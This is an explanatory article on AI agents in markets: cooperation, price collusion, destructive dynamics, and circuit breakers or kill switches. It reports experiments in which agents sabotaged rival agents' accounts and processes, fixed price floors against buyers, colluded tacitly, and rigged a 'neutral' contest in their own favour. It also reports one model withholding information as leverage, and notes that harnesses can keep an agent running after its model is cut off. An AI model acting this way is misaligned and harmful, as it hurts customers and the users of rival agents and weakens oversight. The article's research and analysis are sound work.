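# Collusion and Cooperation among AI Agents in Markets, and Who Can Stop Them When It Goes Wrong

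## What do cooperation, collusion and a circuit breaker mean when the traders are AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, such as by setting a price, sending a message or paying a bill, without a person approving each step. Shoppers and firms have begun to give agents work that people used to do in markets, and both sides of a deal may now be represented by agents. Economists have long studied cartels, price wars and panics among human traders. Much of what they learned carries over, but some of it may not, because anyone can copy software and two rival shops may rent the same model from the same supplier.

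### Model, harness and principal

The language model is only one part of an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also counts whatever gives the model basic functions, such as memory and the "scaffolding" around it. This surrounding program, also called a harness, stores past events, passes the model its goal, and turns the model's text into a purchase or a new price. A model without a harness can recommend a price of 8.99 but cannot post it. If a supplier cuts off access to the model, the harness can often call a different one, so the agent can keep running. Chan and colleagues call one running copy of an agent, with its own user, history and tools, an agent instance. A thousand shops may each run an instance of the same product, and perhaps only one instance misbehaves.

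The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares instructing an agent to writing a contract. Nobody can write down every contingency, so the agent fills the gaps, not always as the principal would have. For example, in November 2026 Reuters journalists gave Meta's shopping agent Muse $200 to buy gifts for five invented relatives (*Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?*, 2026). Muse set a $60 ceiling for athletic shoes and then suggested only Skechers, although Nike and Adidas sell plenty of shoes below that price. That mistake did little harm, but a pricing agent told to "maximise my profit" has more room to fill the gaps badly.

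Few people yet let an AI agent pay for them. About 8% of US shoppers have used one to make a purchase, according to the software company Salesforce in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge*. The Reuters article also gives a figure of 39% for China from the commerce software company Global Payments, though the two companies probably worded the question differently. Coin-Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* reports that around Black Friday 2026 the fraud-prevention firm Accertify found agents placing orders at 55% of the retailers it examined but making well under 1% of all purchases. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a vendor's live count, puts agents' orders over that long weekend at 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, mostly because the count was close to zero a year earlier.

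In some of these purchases, software already acts for both the buyer and the seller. Muse can pass a customer's shopping list to Walmart's Agent Gateway, and Walmart then picks the products, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026). The customer can set a spending limit and approve purchases.

Agents are more common among finance firms, but they do lower-risk work. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, cited by CNA in June 2026, found that 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI. In *Agents of change* (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor, Breeden, said that trading firms mostly limit autonomous AI to lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. Automation is most advanced in pricing, though largely without language models. Algorithms already set prices on digital platforms, as Hadfield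 and Koh note, and German petrol stations adopted them widely from 2017. Most of these programs are crude compared with current language models, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact.

### Cooperation, collusion and plain wreckage

Cooperation in markets is coordination that leaves everyone it affects better off, or at least no worse off. Collusion is coordination among supposed rivals that raises their joint gain at the expense of customers or other outsiders. Destructive dynamics, which nobody sets out to produce, leave the agents' own principals worse off too.

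All of these appeared in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments the AI company ran on its own Claude models. In one experiment, three agents had orders to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon assumed the others were saboteurs, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. In many runs, the agents worked out that they had conflicting instructions, agreed to a truce, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. With Mythos 5, one of the newest models tested, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce.

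Another experiment put three to eight agents into a pricing game. Each was told to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price. When they could message each other privately, one agent pointed out in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round they had agreed on explicit price floors, which was successful cooperation from the sellers' point of view.

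Agents can do damage without being hostile. When agents had to submit jobs through a queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with about 30 automatic requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Breeden worries about a similar problem in finance, called herding, in which agents that respond alike to the same trigger could all sell at once and deepen a fall in prices. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes finer distinctions, though they rarely matter to a bystander in the market. It reserves "miscoordination" for agents that share a goal and still fail to work together, uses "conflict" for agents whose goals differ, and lists feedback loops as a separate risk factor.

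Making agents more cooperative might prevent the sabotage and the flooded queue, but it could also make them better at colluding. For their truce to work, the agents had to work out what the others wanted, propose terms the others would accept, and then stick to them. Agents have to do the same things to keep a price floor. Anthropic suggests a central forum, where agents can agree on protocols, as one possible answer to failures like the flooded queue. But such a forum would also give agents a channel for messages, which is what the pricing agents used to fix their floors. More capable models will not solve this by themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says miscoordination should fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other, but warns that conflict and collusion may get worse.

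A truce between agents can also leave some of their users worse off. In several runs with Mythos 5, the three programming agents agreed to settle their dispute with a performance contest. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents abandoned what their users had asked them to do. A safety goal of making agents cooperative therefore needs to specify with whom they should cooperate and at whose expense. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language models in simulated markets, calls the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation the "boundary problem" and lists it among the field's open challenges.

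### A market with two sellers

In a pricing experiment, at least, one can draw the boundary with numbers. Suppose two sellers offer similar but not identical goods, and each unit costs either of them 2 to make. Each sells

units = 20 − 2 × own price + rival's price.

A seller that raises its price by 1 therefore loses two units of sales, and its rival picks up one of them. Profit is the margin times the units sold:

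profit = (own price − 2) × (20 − 2 × own price + rival's price).

Whatever its rival charges, a seller maximizes this profit by charging 6 plus a quarter of the rival's price. Both sellers can follow this rule at once only if each charges 8, since 6 + 8/4 = 8. Each then sells 12 units at a margin of 6 and earns 72. This competitive price is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. It is well above the cost of 2 because the goods differ, so a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps most of its customers.

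If the two sellers act as one firm, they choose the price that maximizes their joint profit. At a common price, each sells 20 minus that price, and joint profit peaks at 11, the monopoly price. Each then sells 9 units at a margin of 9 and earns 81, more than the 72 it earns when they compete. But each could earn still more by undercutting the other. If one seller stays at 11, the other does best at 8.75, where it earns about 91 and the first seller's profit falls to about 61. The high price should therefore collapse if they play a single round, but over many rounds the prospect of retaliation can hold it up.

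The collusion index places any result on a scale between these two benchmarks:

index = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

At a common price of 9.5 each seller earns 78.75, so the index is 6.75 ÷ 9, or 0.75.

| Common price | Units sold by each | Profit of each | Collusion index | Buyers' loss compared with a price of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (competitive) | 12 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
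| 9.5 | 10.5 | 78.75 | 0.75 | 33.75 |
| 11 (monopoly) | 9 | 81 | 1 | 63 |

The index measures the sellers' extra profit, which doesn't rise in proportion to price. A price of 9.5 is only halfway from 8 to 11 but already brings the sellers three quarters of the extra profit, so the index is 0.75. If both sellers drifted above 14, each would earn less than 72 and the index would turn negative. Something similar happened in 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept reacting to each other until they had raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million, probably without either seller gaining. The index also doesn't show why profits are high, since two badly designed programs stuck at 9.5 score the same 0.75 as a deliberate cartel charging the same price.

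The last column of the table shows why the higher price matters. At a price of 11, the buyers pay 3 more on each of the 18 units they still buy, which costs them 54, and they lose another 9 in value on the six units they no longer buy. The sellers together gain only 18. These amounts come from an invented market, but in general the buyers lose more than the sellers gain, because each unit no longer sold was worth more to the buyer than it cost to make.

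*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) grants that collusion is a danger but proposes that large, broadly distributed gains in cooperative skill tend to do good on balance. It argues that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect, and that gains in the skills of threat and deception tend to cancel out when everyone has them. In the two-seller market, the harm to buyers is three and a half times the sellers' gain. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, which assumes that cooperative skill is broadly distributed, because only the sellers have any here. But that condition is hard to meet. Algorithms already set many online prices, while only about one in twelve US shoppers has ever let an agent buy something. Buyers may catch up, and their agents may learn to bargain as a group, but neither has happened yet.

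### With a message or without

In explicit collusion, the parties communicate to arrange the outcome, for example by agreeing on a price floor. In tacit collusion, they send no messages and make no agreement, but each responds to the other's moves until prices settle above the competitive level. Anthropic ran its pricing game both with and without direct channels between the agents. Without any direct channel, the agents read a public listings board and matched each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also calls collusion. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the price floors, because sellers of similar goods with identical costs would also match prices under full competition, and Anthropic gives no profit figures that would place these runs on the scale from 0 to 1.

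Traditional definitions of collusion usually include secrecy, which fits agents badly because they could collude through a public listings board, where nothing is hidden. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that the line between tacit and explicit collusion may also blur, because agents can communicate in forms very unlike ours and because a common cause can lead two agents to act alike. Anthropic saw a harmless case of such a common cause when 18 of 30 agents running on the same model gave their piece of a software project the same name. Two shops that rent the same model might likewise arrive at the same high price without communicating or even watching each other, and neither "tacit" nor "explicit" describes that very well.

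### Pausing a market and stopping a machine

In her speech, Breeden asked whether markets with AI agents need guardrails like "circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading market-wide. A circuit breaker is a rule that temporarily pauses or limits activity when it crosses a preset threshold. For example, an exchange might halt trading in a share for some minutes after a sudden fall. A kill switch, by contrast, stops a particular system altogether, with no provision for restarting it.

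They also require different knowledge and access. An exchange can pause trading without knowing who placed any of the orders. To kill an agent, someone has to know which instance is at fault and be able to reach it. Chan and colleagues observe that no general system yet ties agents to legal identities when the agents deal with one another. They envisage something like a licence plate, which links a car to a person. Cutting off an agent's model may not stop the agent if its harness can call another model, and some agents may have no operator who could be told to stop them.

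A circuit breaker is close to useless against collusion. Two sellers who both hold their price at 11 cross no threshold, and that stability is part of what makes the arrangement profitable. Switching off one of the two pricing agents would end the coordination, but its owner would then have to set prices some other way or leave buyers with a single seller. For a flooded queue or a wave of selling, though, a pause may be enough. The choice of remedy therefore depends on when agents coordinate in ways that harm other people, and on who, if anyone, can stop them.

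## What do agents gain by cooperating, and how well do they do it?

Agents that find one another and strike bargains could leave many people better off, and rules that keep agents from coordinating would prevent those gains. Somebody who wants to sell a used lamp has to advertise it, answer messages, haggle and arrange the handover. Economists call this effort a transaction cost, and since Ronald Coase's work in 1937 they have used the idea to explain much about how people organise firms and markets.

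### Trades that were not worth the trouble

Suppose a lamp is worth $5 to its owner and $15 to a stranger across town. A sale would create $10 of value, however they split it. But if they each need half an hour to find each other and agree on a price, and they value their time at $20 an hour, the sale costs $20 in time and doesn't happen. If two agents can do the same work for 50 cents each, the owner and the stranger have $9 left to share.

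Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that agents will make many tasks "worth doing" for the first time. An agent need not be better at a task than the person it acts for, because people may accept a slightly worse decision if it takes them almost no effort. Bargaining should change too. Standard models assume that both sides are impatient, but an agent uses only computing power, so it can run many negotiations at once and keep them open for months. One of their examples is an agent that starts bargaining in January 2026 over a rental for summer 2027.

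Agents might also make practical some market designs that demand too much work from people. In deferred acceptance, for example, job seekers apply to their favourite employer, and each employer provisionally keeps its best applicants and rejects the rest. Those rejected apply to their next choice, and this repeats until the rejections stop. At that point, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the match they got. But the procedure requires everyone to submit a full ranking, and hardly anybody will rank a thousand jobs. An agent could draw up the ranking from a few paragraphs about what its principal wants.

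Agents can also create problems by making tasks easy for everyone. If an agent can write a tailored cover letter with almost no effort, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond with fees or limits, and they cite a feature from the network company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge agents for reading their pages. Sellers may learn to make their prices harder to compare. Many people will probably also use an agent owned by the platform they buy on, and that agent may steer them towards whatever earns the platform most. Shahidi and colleagues do not determine the net effect on welfare or quantify the trades that agents would add.

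### Sixty-nine people and their agents

The closest thing to a trial with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 the company set up a classified market for 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, though one bought an employee the same model of snowboard he already owned. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

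The median price was $12, about the level at which haggling stops being worth a person's time, and 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service. These results fit the Coasean argument, but they are a weak test of it because there was no comparison market in which the employees did their own haggling. The participants were also volunteers at an AI company who had each received money to spend.

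Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market alongside the real one. In two of the four, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same two people as buyer and seller. The averages may somewhat overstate the effect of the model, since Opus agents may also have been better at picking which deals to pursue. People who told their agents to bargain aggressively also set higher asking prices, and after adjusting for that, the instruction had no measurable effect on prices.

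The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, even though they had seen their results from all four versions. Anthropic also asked them to rank the four outcomes. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This sample is too small to rule out either indifference or a fair-sized preference for Opus, so the fairness ratings are better evidence.

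A price gap of this kind moves money from one person to another without creating value. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, but they may have taken those deals from other people. The four versions produced 782 deals. The real version, where every agent ran on Opus, had 186, while the other three averaged nearly 199. There is no sign in these totals that stronger agents make the whole market bigger, though one of the other three versions was also all Opus. If a better agent mainly gets its user a bigger share, and the users who lose out can't tell, they have no reason to complain or switch.

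### Working in groups

Agents can also cooperate by dividing up a job. In the same set of experiments as the pricing game and the sabotage, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source programs and review each other's findings. With the model Mythos Preview, this swarm found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or nearly ten per million tokens. Independent agents, each searching its own section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million.

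However, roughly half of the swarm's discoveries lay outside the core directories, where the independent agents were told to concentrate. In core code alone, the swarm's rate was about five per million, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so the methods complement each other well. The swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But Anthropic doesn't report results for agents that could search anywhere but couldn't communicate, so it is hard to say how much of the swarm's advantage came from cooperation and how much from the freedom to search more widely.

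Agents did worse when they built one program together than when they hunted bugs, where each could mostly ignore the others' mistakes. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, and all the games were bad. Agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 made conflicting changes to the same files, and few of those changes reached the finished program. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

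Groups also struggled to pool what they knew. In another experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts of its own, which together pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 did so in about 85% of cases, and groups running on other models in only 17% to 36%. A group choosing at random would have been right half the time, so for most models discussion tended to entrench the wrong answer. Human groups have a similar weakness.

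### When helping costs nothing

These results don't show whether agents fail to help because they can't or because they won't. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. They placed ten copies of one model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task needed four pieces of information out of 100, most of which other agents held. A public directory listed who had what. Agents could request and send as much information as they liked, and senders kept a copy, so an agent lost nothing by helping. Only the agent that submitted a task earned money for it, but the instructions told every agent to maximise the whole group's revenue, which meant helping the others.

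A simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request and submits immediately completes about 204 tasks. The table gives each model's output as a percentage of that. In the third column, software makes all the requests, so a low score suggests that agents don't share. In the fourth, software answers all the requests, so a low score suggests that agents are bad at asking or at finishing their work.

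| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 performed nearly perfectly when it didn't have to share information, but very badly when it did. In 39% of its recorded private thoughts, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game gave agents nothing to bargain over. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never recorded such thoughts. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but was poor at completing its own tasks.

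o3-mini is a less clear example of a model that withholds information than Yadav and colleagues suggest. In the ordinary game, it answered 95% of requests. Its output fell from 50% to 17% only when software took over making the requests, so the stream of automatic requests may itself have changed how the model behaved.

Small changes recovered some of the lost output. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth as much as a task, nearly tripled o3's output, but only to about half of the maximum. Explicit instructions to ask for everything, send when asked and submit at once doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding public messages, other agents' earnings and the agent's own earlier thoughts helped several of the weaker models but cut Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

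### When helping costs something

In a market, helping someone else usually means earning less yourself. The standard model of this is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

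Early language models were fairly cooperative in this game. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical human over 100 rounds. Recent models cooperate less when the game lasts a single round and the prompt tells them to maximise their own points. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always defected under those conditions across four such dilemmas, while the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most of them. Defecting was the correct choice given the models' instructions, so the result shows competence at least as much as selfishness.

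Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules to encourage cooperation. Under the original rules, groups of mixed models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperating. When the agents could write binding contracts, they achieved 80%. For example, a contract might require anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. A player then gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to defect. The agents achieved 70% when a neutral mediator could choose for both players, and 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner. When they met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record, they achieved only 23% to 32%, and they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Reputation may therefore be a weak way to sustain cooperation in markets where most buyers and sellers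 are strangers.

How much agents cooperate also depends heavily on the model. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, mostly in ten-round games, and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was near the top, although it had defected in the single-round games, so the set-up matters a lot too. Some models also behaved very differently in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time, whereas Gemini 3 Pro dropped from above 54% to zero. The exact rankings are somewhat uncertain because the largest models played only against fixed strategies, once each, while the cheaper ones also played each other.

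Agents can cooperate less when they see more of their past interactions. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had seven open models play games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds they could see. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. With GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with eighty. One defection provokes another, and a longer history keeps earlier defections visible. Replacing the history with an invented, friendlier one of the same length restored much of the cooperation, while asking the models to reason step by step often made the decline steeper. Whoever builds the harness decides how much history an agent sees, so a principal can change this without changing the model.

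Some cooperation is little more than habit. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gave six players 40 units each and asked them to fill a common pool of 120 over ten rounds. If they fell short, there was a known risk that a catastrophe would wipe out everyone's remaining units. A player who contributes a fair share keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps all 40 unless the catastrophe happens, so contributing makes sense for the group only when the risk is above one half. Four of the five models contributed about a fair share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero. Most models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own payoff mattered. In mixed groups, one agent that held back in the final round could make the whole group miss its target.

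### Does cooperation grow with capability?

Agents' ability to coordinate probably improves as models advance. Newer Claude models were better at pooling hidden facts and at ending the sabotage with a truce, though Anthropic warns that coordination doesn't simply emerge from greater intelligence, and this evidence covers only its own models. Willingness to cooperate shows no consistent trend. In Affonso's games, cooperation among OpenAI's "mini" models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, while Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57% over four versions. Within a generation, larger models tended to cooperate more. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ranking and its output in their simulated company, but they tested only eight models, all from 2025, which is too few to settle the matter.

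More capable agents may be better at finding ways to cooperate when it benefits them. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users keep switching to whichever model earns the most. Under the original rules, cooperation nearly disappeared. When the same partners met repeatedly, it rose from 59% of the possible gain to 99%, without a contract or mediator. Rival sellers are in a similar position because they meet in the same market every day and can see each other's prices.

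## How do pricing agents keep prices high without communicating?

Two sellers that compete every day can keep prices high without communicating if each expects the other to respond to a price cut. In the two-seller market described earlier, each seller earns 81 per period at the high price of 11, compared with 72 at the competitive price of 8.

### What a price cut costs

Suppose each seller charges 11 as long as the other does, and charges 8 forever once either has cut its price. A seller that cheats does best by cutting to 8.75. In that period it sells 13.5 units at a margin of 6.75 and earns 91.1, which is 10.1 more than the 81 it earns by charging 11. In every later period it earns 72, which is 9 less than if it had kept charging 11. The punishment is believable because a seller whose rival charges 8 can do no better than charge 8 itself.

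Whether cheating pays depends on how much the seller cares about later profits. Let w be the weight it gives to next period's profit compared with this period's, so that a profit two periods away has the weight w × w, and so on. The future losses then add up to 9 × w ÷ (1 − w), and cheating doesn't pay if

9 × w ÷ (1 − w) ≥ 10.125, which means w ≥ 0.53.

Most firms easily meet this condition. At an interest rate of 5% a year, w is about 0.95 if the sellers change their prices once a year, and very close to 1 if they change them daily. Colluding at a lower price requires a smaller w. If both sellers charge 9.5, the most either can gain by cutting its price is 2.5, and the w needed falls to 0.27. A price of 9.5 still brings three quarters of the extra profit, so modest collusion is safer and nearly as profitable.

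The threshold rises if the rival is slow to respond, because the cheater then collects 91.1 for longer. w must be at least 0.73 if the rival takes two periods to respond, 0.88 if it takes five, and 0.94 if it takes ten. A cheater gets a month of extra sales if its rival is a shopkeeper who checks its window once a month, but only an hour if the rival uses a program that reads its website every hour. Hidden prices make collusion harder for the same reason. A seller that can't see its rival's discounts notices only that its own sales have dropped, and can't easily tell whether the cause is a secret price cut or weak demand.

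More sellers also raise the threshold. In the simplest case, the goods are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Each of n colluding sellers earns 1/n of the monopoly profit each period, while a cheater can take nearly all of it for one period but earns nothing afterwards. Cheating is then no more profitable than colluding if w is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.9 for ten.

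This shows only that a high price can last once the sellers reach it. Charging 8 forever is just as stable, and so are many prices in between. Members of a human cartel can meet and pick one, but sellers that never talk have to find the same price, and a way of defending it, by watching each other. Economists have generally thought this very hard for people to do.

### A program that learns to punish

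Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that many of the simple pricing programs already in use learn from new data and adjust their prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) asked whether a simple program could discover collusion by itself. Most later research on colluding AI builds on this study.

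They used Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error how much each price is worth after each recent history. The program keeps a table. Each row stands for a history, here the two prices that the sellers charged in the last period, and each column for a price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the profit that the price will bring, both now and later. After every period, the program corrects the one cell it has just used:

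new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + w × best estimate in the row for the new history).

The program starts with no knowledge of the market, and nobody tells it to collude. At first it picks prices at random, but over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate in the current row.

A punishment in such a table is a low price in the rows where somebody has just undercut. If one program happens to learn low prices for those rows, undercutting becomes less profitable for the other program, which then lowers its estimates of what undercutting will earn. Both programs can end up keeping prices high when they were high in the last round and charging low prices after one of them undercuts.

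The simulated market had two sellers with similar but not identical products, and customers could also buy nothing. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment, each lasting until neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. In the main experiment, the collusion index averaged 0.85. It stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of random exploration.

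But a high index alone doesn't prove collusion. A 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning programs kept output low and prices high even when they had no memory and gave no weight to future profits. Such programs can't punish rivals, so they had probably just failed to learn.

To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues took control of one program after prices had settled and made it undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period. The first program, again setting its own price, also stayed low, and then both climbed back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first program ended up worse off than if it had never undercut.

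The programs seem to be punishing price cuts, not just drifting back to a habitual price after a disturbance. When the forced cut was small, both programs priced even lower in the next period before they recovered, which drift would not explain. And when the programs had no memory, the index fell almost to the level that rounding prices to the 15 allowed values could produce by itself.

Unlike the sellers in the worked example above, none of the programs learned to punish a price cut forever. They still tried random prices now and then while learning, so permanent punishment would soon have trapped them at a low price. They learned a milder punishment instead, which lets high prices return after an accidental cut.

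The index responded to changes in the market mostly as the theory predicts:

| Market | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers (main experiment) | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 0.71 |
| Two sellers, random swings in demand | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| Two impatient sellers (w = 0.35) | 0.16 |

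The last row is a useful check because collusion at the monopoly price in this market needs a w of at least about 0.4 if punishment lasts forever, and the programs priced close to competitively when w was lower. The results for three and four sellers are more worrying because early laboratory experiments with people often found silent collusion with two sellers, but rarely with three and almost never with four, though some later experiments found more of it.

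However, the programs learn very slowly. With middling settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take years even if each period lasted only a few minutes. They begin to collude well before that, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But a program mostly learns how to deal with one particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

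### Language models start with a head start

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about business before it sets its first price, so it might not need long practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4 in almost the same market. Two agents set prices for 300 periods. Each received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with its own notes from earlier periods. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit but didn't describe the demand for the product or mention that the competitor was a machine. The agents couldn't send each other messages.

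Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, which differed by a few lines. A shop owner could write either version without thinking of collusion. In the first, they told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the second, they encouraged it to explore and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to joint profits close to a monopolist's.

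Agents with the first version consistently said yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price usually sells more, so the remark about selling more gave the model no new information. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on. Those with the first version wrote more about staying within a profitable price range, while those with the second wrote more about undercutting and exploring. Fish and colleagues compare this with a survey by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which human managers with higher cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high while others favoured undercutting.

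Some agents also wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned one, but 221 of those were about avoiding it. What a model writes may have little to do with what it does, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans affected prices. They went back to an early point in each run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, deleted its other notes and let it set the next price. On average, prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup.

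The content of the implanted sentences affected prices, whether or not deleting the notes also did. When Fish and colleagues deleted the notes and implanted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by about the same amount. Still, an effect of 5% explains only a small part of why prices were high. The sentence about price wars had less effect on agents with the first version of the instructions, perhaps because they were already cautious.

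The evidence that these agents punish each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price varied with its competitor's price in the previous period. With the first version of the instructions, a competitor's price cut of 1 was followed by a cut of about 0.10 by the agent, and roughly half of that carried over into each following period. With the second version, the agent's cut was only 0.02. These results are consistent with reward and punishment, as Fish and colleagues say, but the punishment looks very mild.

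A response this mild would not deter anyone in the two-seller market above. Cutting the price from 11 to 8.75 for one period gains 10.1, and a rival that responded this weakly would take back only about 4 of that over all later periods. The comparison is rough, because the two markets differ and agents may respond more sharply to a big cut than to the small price changes that dominate such data. Still, the expectation of a price war may do more to keep prices up than an actual price war would. If that expectation is exaggerated, some economists would call the outcome a mistake rather than collusion, though buyers would pay the same price either way.

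Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4, which is now an old model. They did the pricing runs in December 2023 and January 2024, and the tests with implanted sentences in September and October 2024. In an August 2026 revision, they report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when demand is noisy. They don't know what in a model's training leads it to avoid price wars.

### Producing less and dividing the market

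In some industries, firms decide how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. Economists call this Cournot competition. Firms that collude in such a market produce less or divide the market between them.

Suppose two firms can each make two goods at a cost of 2 per unit, and the price of each good is 14 minus the total number of units of that good produced. If both firms make both goods and compete, each produces 4 units of each good. The price is 6, and each firm earns 16 on each good, or 32 in total. If each firm makes only one good and leaves the other to its rival, it produces 6 units, the price rises to 8, and it earns 36. This division is also easy to police when output is visible, because a firm that breaks it must start selling a good it had not sold before.

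According to *Institutional AI*, Lin and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models with a lasting memory divide markets in this way without messages or instructions to collude. *Institutional AI* then repeated the experiment with six pairings of models, three of which combined different models. Half of the 90 runs without safeguards ended in severe collusion. The severity rating depends on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each market became. This is indirect evidence of collusion, since firms may also specialise for innocent reasons, such as when one makes a good more cheaply.

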